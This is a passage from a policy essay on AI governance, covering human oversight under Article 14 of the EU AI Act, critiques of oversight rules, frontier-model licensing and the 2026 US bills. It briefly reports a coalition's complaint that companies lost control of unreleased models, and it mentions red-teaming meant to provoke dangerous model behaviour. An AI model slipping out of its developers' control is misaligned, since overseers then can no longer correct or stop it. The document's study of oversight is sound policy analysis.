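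This is partly a moral claim, since it assumes that people deserve an answer from someone who could have acted differently. But whether an organisation has assigned responsibility is a question of fact. An inspector could choose a rejected application and ask who could have reversed the result, what that person knew and whether they looked at the application. If nobody at the organisation can say, appointing an overseer has not achieved its purpose.

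The person who answers for a decision does not have to be the one who pays for the harm it causes. The Act's fines fall on organisations. Critics still fear that overseers will take the blame for faults they could not have prevented, becoming what the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, calls a "liability sponge". An organisation can also be responsible without naming an individual for each decision. The argument for naming one is strongest when the affected person wants to know how someone weighed their particular circumstances, because they cannot learn that from a company's general policy.

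### A switch instead of a signature

Baum and Laux argue that having a person sign off every decision can give less protection than having a supervisor who signs off none but is ready and able to step in.

Baum and Laux distinguish the signer, a human in the loop, from the supervisor, a human on the loop. The signer has a constitutive role and acts as a gate, while the supervisor has a corrective role and acts as a switch. The two roles correspond to adjacent levels on an older scale of automation. At level five, the computer acts if a person approves, and at level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the kind of role the person has.

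As worded, the data protection rule depends only on whether a decision was fully automated. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every rejection without reading anything could therefore seem to satisfy it. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, which Baum and Laux take to mean that the overseer is prepared and able to reduce the risks substantially.

Suppose a hiring tool rejects 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter has seven hours to check its work. If she must approve every rejection, she has about 25 seconds for each. If the rejections go out automatically after two days unless she objects, she can spend eight minutes on each of 50 applications, which might include borderline scores, unusual careers and a random sample. If the tool misreads part-time work, she is then more likely to notice, and she can stop the whole batch.

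Faas and colleagues observed a similar problem in workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors that matched the system's known weaknesses, or to make sure borderline cases received fair grades. These were participants' impressions of a short exercise, so they do not show which method catches more errors.

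The corrective arrangement also has a drawback. In the hiring example, nobody reads the other 950 applications, so the recruiter may detect a pattern that affects many people but miss a single misread application. Her careful review of the sample doesn't help the person who sent it. Sampling is therefore better at catching systematic faults than isolated ones. It also does little for dignity unless rejected applicants can ask her to look at their case.

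The employer also cannot just replace human approval of each decision with a way to stop the system. The preamble to the data protection law gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of the decisions it restricts, so rejections that go out by default could be unlawful. Data protection authorities also interpret the older rule more strictly than its wording suggests, because they do not accept a token gesture as human involvement. The choice between the two laws is therefore less stark in practice, and an employer may have to satisfy both.

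To intervene effectively, overseers need the means to do so, such as a working override button, as well as enough knowledge to recognise when they should intervene, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues adopt these four conditions from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. An exhausted recruiter lacks the necessary control, and one whose bonus depends on processing applications quickly may lack the motivation.

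### What supporters do not claim

Article 14 is one of several requirements and deals mainly with the risks that the others leave, so the case for oversight does not require overseers to catch every error.

Supporters can also accept that some systems allow only limited supervision. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a trade-off in which the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and governance it needs. On this view, a fast-acting system with a weak overseer must meet a higher standard before release.

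Oversight can also be split among several people, as Baum and Laux recommend: one supervises individual decisions, another reviews patterns across many of them, and a third checks whether the organisation follows the law and its own rules. This is particularly useful when the only plausible overseer is the person who works with the system every day. A recruiter who has approved a tool's rankings for months may be reluctant to conclude that they were wrong, whereas an auditor in another department has less reason to defend them.

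Finally, Article 14 does not make the overseer responsible for deciding whether the organisation should have the system. A recruiter who believes that no company should use software to rank applicants for this job can tell her manager, but the article does not oblige the company to reconsider.

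## The case for making institutions justify AI before it is used

Some critics of human oversight think it starts too late. They want organisations to justify using a system at all before asking anyone to oversee it.

### What Green found in 41 policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. These counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide, because the collection is not a random sample and ten of the documents concern controversial risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare.

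Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving people discretion has not helped much either. US judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool would release. None of the policies defines "meaningful". "Can a human overseer catch the machine's mistakes?" examines the experiments behind this finding.

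Human oversight is difficult in part because agencies usually adopt an algorithm for its ability to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

However, Green defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The criticism therefore applies most directly to a recruiter who must approve every rejection, and less to one who studies a sample and can stop the whole batch, which Article 14 would also allow.

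### How oversight can make a bad system look acceptable

Green also finds that oversight rules give flawed systems legitimacy. If lawmakers and the public believe that a person will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the agency should use the system.

Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and required the scores to come with a list of those concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to use a score that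 must not change any.

Green concludes from this that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. Even perfect oversight would not address objections to a system's purpose, such as opposition to any police use of facial recognition. Better oversight might make such a system harder to oppose.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. It is harder to show that agencies would have rejected bad systems without an oversight rule, and Green relies on individual cases for this.

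Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the argument to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person does. They recommend asking how the person affects decisions and whether research demonstrates that effect. They also argue that the law can encourage vague claims. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had an incentive to claim human involvement.

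### The operator who takes the blame

Oversight rules can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but blamed the arrest on a "horrible investigation", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the position these officers were in. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

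One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's self-driving mode disabled them. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was unlikely to be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

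The driver was partly to blame, since she was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching an automated system and taking over suddenly in an emergency, which people are known to do badly. Blaming only the driver overlooked the people who designed that job and the software.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer when the story became public.

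Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so the AI Act's fines on organisations do not remove the problem. An employer can still discipline a recruiter for missing an error she had no time to find.

Product rules might make this more likely. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame if the handover fails. Article 14 could have a similar effect if a provider can point to a working override button whenever a recruiter fails to use it.

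### Twelve assumptions about oversight

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS lists twelve assumptions that make oversight seem more reliable than it is. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and machines interact, and three are about the overseers.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers planned for | Road markings that a self-driving car relies on are missing or damaged |
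| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker, Babylon Health, missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A recommendation steers the choice before the person makes it |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score that was only meant to advise them |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that adjusted England's 2020 exam grades |
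| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system, which contributed to two fatal crashes |
| Overseers have the means to override the system | Polish job centre advisers could change a jobseeker's category, but had heavy workloads and little guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing |
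| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge it |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in how to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
| Overseers are able to do it | Uber's safety driver was distracted |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Australian officials had targets that rewarded issuing many welfare debt notices, not accurate ones |

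These cases show how oversight can fail but not how often it does, and some involve simple automation rather than AI. Still, managers caused or worsened several of the failures. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could in theory reject a false debt, but management wanted volume. Better training for overseers would not have solved either problem.

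The EDPS would keep human overseers. It recommends giving them enough time, having a second person check critical decisions, and inserting test cases to keep them alert, as airports do by adding fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage. It also wants institutional review to complement human oversight, for example public evaluation and approval before deployment, and cites Green in support. Green goes further and would make institutional review the main safeguard.

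### What an agency would have to prove

Green's proposal has two stages. Suppose a city council wants software to help its staff decide benefit claims. In the first stage, the council must justify the plan in a written report. The council has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", which a use crosses if it is so harmful that no safeguard could make it acceptable.

The council then has to consider how much discretion the decision requires and use rigorous tests and access to the code and training data to judge how far it can trust the algorithm. If a reliable algorithm only has to apply a fixed income limit, it could decide most claims itself, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If officials need to weigh each family's circumstances and the algorithm is unreliable, they should decide without it. In the remaining cases, officials should decide alone unless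 research shows that the algorithm helps them.

If people and software are to work together, the council also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the tool. The council could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that officials can oversee it and make better decisions with it. The council would also need a plan for monitoring the officials afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green puts the burden of proof on the council, and argues that everyone should assume oversight will not work unless there is evidence that it does.

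In the second stage, the council publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the request. National agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded. Compulsory approval resembles a licence for each use, although "The case for central licensing" mainly concerns permits from specialist regulators.

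Green designed this process for governments. The first stage would be easier to apply to private companies than the second, because a supermarket chain, for example, has no voters to approve its hiring tool.

### Designing institutions on the assumption that people fail

Laux, who later co-wrote the paper comparing gates and switches, supports Green's demand for evidence and adds safeguards for the people who do the checking. They may lack competence, or have incentives to overlook problems. Laux's solution is "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Citizens have better reasons to trust a government if elections, courts and divided powers limit the damage that bad officials can do. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight:

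- **Justification:** organisations explain why they use a system and test whether their overseers are effective.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they are less tempted to please a provider in return for repeat business.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, so that one person's bias or bad motives matter less.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no oversight body has all the power, and bodies with similar expertise check one another.
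- **Justiciability and accountability:** people affected by a system can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out whether human involvement is real and how well overseers perform in tests.

These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to gain experience. Group decisions can also amplify errors, and Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgements. This gives reason to doubt how much the AI Act's two-person check for biometric identification improves accuracy, though the check may still guard against one person's bad motives.

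### What a review before use cannot do

Reviewers can examine how a tool performs across thousands of claims, but they cannot foresee the claimant whose employer reports a year's wages in the wrong month, so someone has to deal with that case when it arises. Green accepts this and does not want to remove people from decisions altogether. Proof that the software is accurate also would not satisfy a claimant who wants a hearing.

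A more serious objection is that institutions fail too. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had expert advisers in 2020, but its algorithm still gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual required non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the society. The officials behind Robodebt would presumably have written a favourable report about their own scheme. *Loomis* is also an awkward example for Green, because the institution that accepted COMPAS was a state's highest court.

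Green's proposal would make some of these failures less likely, because agencies would have to publish their evidence and could not approve their own plans. But an elected council might still approve a popular system that harms a minority, and its approval could make the system look more legitimate than a recruiter's signature would. Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty, especially about fairness, where people disagree about what a good result is.

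Green also admits that involving the public properly remains difficult, and presents the Cambridge ordinance as a procedure to copy without evidence that it has led to better decisions. If agencies must prove that human oversight works before they rely on it, it seems reasonable to ask for similar proof that institutional review works.

### How much of Green's proposal is in the AI Act

Defenders of the Act can reply that its documentation duties and fundamental rights assessments already make organisations justify their systems. The Act adopts several parts of Green's proposal but mostly leaves out those that would let someone block a use.

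- **Red lines:** Green thought the 2021 proposal contained too few. The final Act bans more uses but still allows police to use facial recognition under certain conditions.
- **Trustworthiness:** the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, but mostly lets them assess their own compliance.
- **Need for discretion:** the Act does not make deployers ask whether a decision depends too much on individual judgement for software to play a part.
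- **Evidence that oversight works:** Laux concluded that the 2021 proposal did not require tests of this. The final Act's general testing duty for providers may cover it, but deployers do not have to prove that their oversight arrangements are effective.
- **Monitoring after adoption:** deployers must monitor their systems, but the Act does not specifically require them to study when overseers override the output.
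- **Public approval:** Article 27 gives the public no chance to comment on an assessment, and nobody has to approve it.

The Digital Omnibus could weaken even the existing assessment. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is pleased that fundamental rights assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them. But it fears that deployers will use the option of referring to their data protection assessments as a shortcut. A council could then examine carefully how its benefits software handles personal data and pay less attention to whether the software treats disabled claimants fairly.

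## The case for central licensing

Green wants public bodies to justify their use of AI to voters or elected representatives. Supporters of licensing would give the decision to a specialist regulator, which could also judge private companies' use of AI.

Weaker measures can look much like a licence, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the regulator does nothing. If the law requires a licence, the system stays off the market. If the regulator can only block a system, it goes on sale unless the regulator acts in time. If the law only requires the developer to test or report, the system can go on sale even if the regulator objects.

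### Licensing a use, a developer or a model

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) propose licences for AI in high-risk uses. Before anyone deploys a system, its developer would have to show that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They regard the AI Act as a first attempt at such a scheme, but want it to go further and to make developers' justifications more transparent.

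Under a licence requirement, the provider of a hiring tool could no longer rely on its own assessment and would have to convince a regulator. A provider with no evidence about how its tool treats older applicants could not sell it. The system must also be appropriate, so the regulator could consider its purpose as well as its quality. It might refuse a tool that accurately predicts which applicants will take parental leave, on the grounds that employers have no legitimate use for the prediction.

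*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep an algorithm off the market until trials proved it safe and effective, and restrict its use afterwards. The sorting matters because no agency could run trials on every program.

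A licence can also cover a company, as a banking licence does. The regulator then examines the company's competence, security and management without having to approve each product. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something close to this to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the licence. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime that would have covered advanced general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

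The remaining option is to license a single model, or the training run that produces it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues that frontier models need special rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and the capabilities can spread quickly. It calls for safety standards, registration and reporting, and presents licences as one way to make developers comply. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

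These licences can apply to assembling the hardware, training the model or deploying it (Smith, 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*). In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A single deployment licence could also impose conditions on how the developer had trained the model.

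Smith warns against looking only at deployment, because a foreign government could steal a model from a poorly protected data centre before its release. Internal use can also be risky. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. A licence required only when customers get access would come too late for either problem.

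What a regulator should license depends on the harm. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger exists wherever people use it, so it makes sense to license the model. Whether job applicants are rejected unfairly depends on how an employer uses a particular tool, so a regulator would learn little about that from licensing the underlying language model.

### From application to appeal

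A licensing scheme starts with a threshold, because a regulator cannot examine every model. Proposals often count the arithmetic operations used in training, since a developer can estimate these in advance. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, suggests 10²⁵ in its Advanced AI Framework, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The AI Act also uses 10²⁵ operations, as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks.

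The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Anthropic notes that developers may come to need less computation to train a dangerous model, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold could stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

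A developer above the threshold would then apply for a licence. The FRONTIER Act licenses the private organisations that would assess developers, rather than models, but its procedure shows what an application could involve. The applicant must submit a plan covering its tests and metrics, how it will get faults corrected, and how its methods will keep pace with the technology. It must also describe its staff's qualifications and prove its independence from the AI industry. The regulator can grant the licence only if it finds every element of the plan adequate.

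For a model, much of the evidence would come from tests. Smith recommends evaluations at regular intervals during training, before release and continuously afterwards. These should include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer would also have to show that it can protect the model from hackers and dishonest employees.

The regulator then needs a standard for deciding. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $1 billion. A regulator that allowed no more than a one in 100,000 chance of such a disaster would refuse the model regardless of its benefits. Both approaches would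 rely on rough estimates because, according to Smith, technical evaluations of national security risks are severely underdeveloped.

The regulator can approve a model with conditions. For example, it could let a developer offer the model through its own website but forbid it to publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. Smith also suggests limiting which employees can access the weights and monitoring what users ask and how the model responds.

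After approval, the developer would have to report problems. Anthropic proposes a 15-day limit for reporting serious safety incidents. A major change could require a new review. The FRONTIER Act's examples of changes that may call for a new risk assessment include publishing the weights and letting customers retrain the model in a new way.

If the developer broke the conditions or new evidence showed that the model was unsafe, the regulator could withdraw the licence. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off access, but badly for one that people have already downloaded. A regulator would therefore have reason to demand stronger evidence before letting a developer publish a model's weights.

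The developer also needs a way to appeal. Anthropic proposes a fast court procedure and a rule requiring the regulator to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike. Under a true licence, the model would normally stay off the market during the appeal, so a slow appeal could do as much commercial damage as a refusal.

Smith considers where a US licensing body could sit. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls and AI testing, while the Energy Department has national laboratories, powerful computers and knowledge of nuclear secrets. Others would prefer a new agency. Smith thinks the body needs technical staff, money, computing power and, above all, speed. In the EU, the AI Office would be an obvious candidate because it already supervises general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission restrict or recall these models, but developers do not need its approval before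 release.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

Human oversight of a system in use helps only while someone can still correct its mistakes. Nobody can recall an engineered virus after it has spread, or a model that thousands of people have copied. For harms like these, the last useful decision comes before release, and requiring a licence ensures that a public authority takes part in that decision.

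The argument is weaker for ordinary high-risk systems, whose providers can usually repair or withdraw them. However, Malgieri and Pasquale argue that people harmed by AI have had little recourse, and sometimes none. Correcting a hiring tool may help next year's applicants without helping those it has already rejected. Whether this justifies requiring a licence depends on how many people would be harmed before the correction and what people would lose if licensing delayed a useful system.

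Licensing can prevent irreversible harm only if reviewers recognise the danger in time. Smith acknowledges that even leading developers discover new capabilities after release. "Can a central authority judge AI systems before release?" examines how well such reviews work.

### Who has to prove what

When a law relies on penalties after the event, someone has to show that the company did wrong. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can't see the training data or other candidates' scores, but the developer can test the tool on thousands of applications and compare the results by age or sex. Malgieri and Pasquale would therefore make the developer prove that its system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate.

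If nobody has studied whether a hiring tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the lack of evidence currently protects the provider. Central licensing would keep the tool off the market for lack of that evidence, so the provider would have a commercial reason to pay for the study.

The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach to emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary would have to justify an order to suspend a model if the developer asked for a hearing. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to prove a danger that the developer understands better.

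A developer could still choose flattering tests or leave out bad results. Anthropic's own framework says that self-assessment is not enough. Under it, an outside evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and could question its staff. A licensing authority would need at least as much access to check whether a developer had met its burden of proof.

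### A regulator that sees every case

A supermarket chain that buys a hiring tool has little reason to employ machine learning specialists, and thousands of other employers are in the same position. A central regulator could hire such specialists once and have them review every licence application. It could also compare products, and if it found a fault in one company's model, it would know to check the others.

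Governments have some knowledge and facilities that developers lack. OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, takes this as a reason for the government to carry out evaluations itself. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

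The government would first have to acquire technical staff and access to the models, and Khan warns that secrecy rules could make it hard to share intelligence with the evaluators. The argument also depends on how many systems need a licence. A regulator might examine a handful of frontier models in depth each year, but licensing every high-risk use would require it to examine many hiring, exam-marking and credit-scoring systems, each requiring knowledge of a different field. Tutt's classes would help limit this workload.

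### Refusal instead of a fine

A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The FRONTIER Act caps the fine for most violations at $1 million per violation per day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could pay that for a year and lose less than 1% of its revenue. The AI Act's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover is higher, but the company pays only after the authority has found the breach and completed its case.

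Refusing a licence deprives the company of the product's income from the first day. The regulator can do this before anyone has been hurt, and without calculating how much a harm was worth. It may hesitate to hold back a product that millions of people want, but it has the less drastic option of attaching conditions to a licence.

### The same rule for every rival

A developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. Requiring every developer to have a licence reduces this disadvantage. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that AI which speeds up AI development will increase competitive pressure, and that no single company should decide the pace. ARI and the other signatories of the Senate letter go further and want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards.

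Licensing could also make government intervention more predictable. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. The episode suggests that a government without a licensing law may still restrict a model it considers dangerous. A licensing law could require the government to publish its criteria, explain each decision and provide a right of appeal.

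A common rule does not bind developers in countries that have not adopted it. It can also favour large companies that can afford to comply. "Can a central authority judge AI systems before release?" discusses this second objection.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Three years after Altman's testimony, OpenAI no longer proposed a licence. Under its blueprint of June 2026, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI, before releasing them. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the force of this duty to test would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release.

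Anthropic has moved towards supporting stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company did not know what form the risks would take, so it supported transparency laws rather than more detailed rules that might have missed the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation, and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

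US aviation law requires official approval of an aircraft design, but Anthropic's framework does not require equivalent approval for AI models. Instead, it sets out options for giving an agency power to block or deter releases. The agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was biased, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

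One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would make political interference harder by preventing the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. But if the developer and the evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could do nothing, even if its own experts disagreed. Another option would make the agency go to court for each remedy, with faster action for imminent risks.

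Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. By December, members of Congress had proposed measures at least as strong.

### The bills in Congress

The original FRONTIER Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed assessor, but none of these developers would need permission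 to release a model.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill more than 50 people. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per day. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* accurately calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", because it mostly requires information and allows intervention only in emergencies.

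The House received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and sent it to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that this version would no longer override stronger state laws, but that Obernolte has not formally backed it.

US senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a block in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The senators had not agreed on who should test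 the models, and had published no text by mid-September. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the bills, although it does not create a full licensing regime.

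The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in their development. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a way to ban fully automated AI research. Human oversight would remain, but a central authority would decide how much of it a developer needs.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the only one of these bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. In his September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not leave AI companies to regulate themselves.

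Other proposals use different tools. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 23 September 2026). A permanent ban differs from a licence because no evidence of safety could lift it.

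| Proposal | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | True licence for each advanced model | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding standards and a power to block | Discussion draft |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Duty of care and a power to block | Talks stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Duty to report and undergo assessment, with an emergency power to block | Original sent to committee in July; revised version available |
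| Lieu's bill | Emergency power to shut down a model | Proposed in July |
| Anthropic's framework | Duty to test, with options for a power to block or deter | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Duty to test | Company proposal |

The two company frameworks and the FRONTIER Act concentrate on catastrophic risks. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. A job applicant treated unfairly by a hiring tool would therefore gain little from any of the three. Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would help that applicant more directly, but Congress is debating rules for the most powerful models.

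If the SAFE AI Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Even if the new Congress passed the act in its first month, developers would not have to comply with those measures until the middle of 2028.

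## The case for standards-based certification

A licensing authority has to decide for itself whether a system is safe enough. Under certification, experts first publish a standard that sets out what "safe enough" requires, and an assessor then checks each system against it.

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products through laws that set essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards. The law on lifts, for example, requires that a lift be safe to ride in. The AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems.

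### From a broad duty to a test

Harmonised standards should turn the Act's broad duties into checks that an engineer can carry out. The word "effectively" in Article 14 is too vague to test a hiring tool against, so a standard could require checks of whether a recruiter can reverse a rejection, how long that takes and whether the tool records the reversal.

The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

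1. The Commission asks one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations to write standards. For high-risk AI, it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. The request covers Article 14, among others.
2. CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations made up of national standards bodies, draft the text. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings and explain the law, but they do not write the standards or vote on them.
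3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft. The members of CEN and CENELEC then vote on the final version.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the request and gives the protection that the law requires.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

The standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited. Authorities must then presume that the system of a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Providers can use their own methods instead, but then they have to demonstrate compliance without the presumption.

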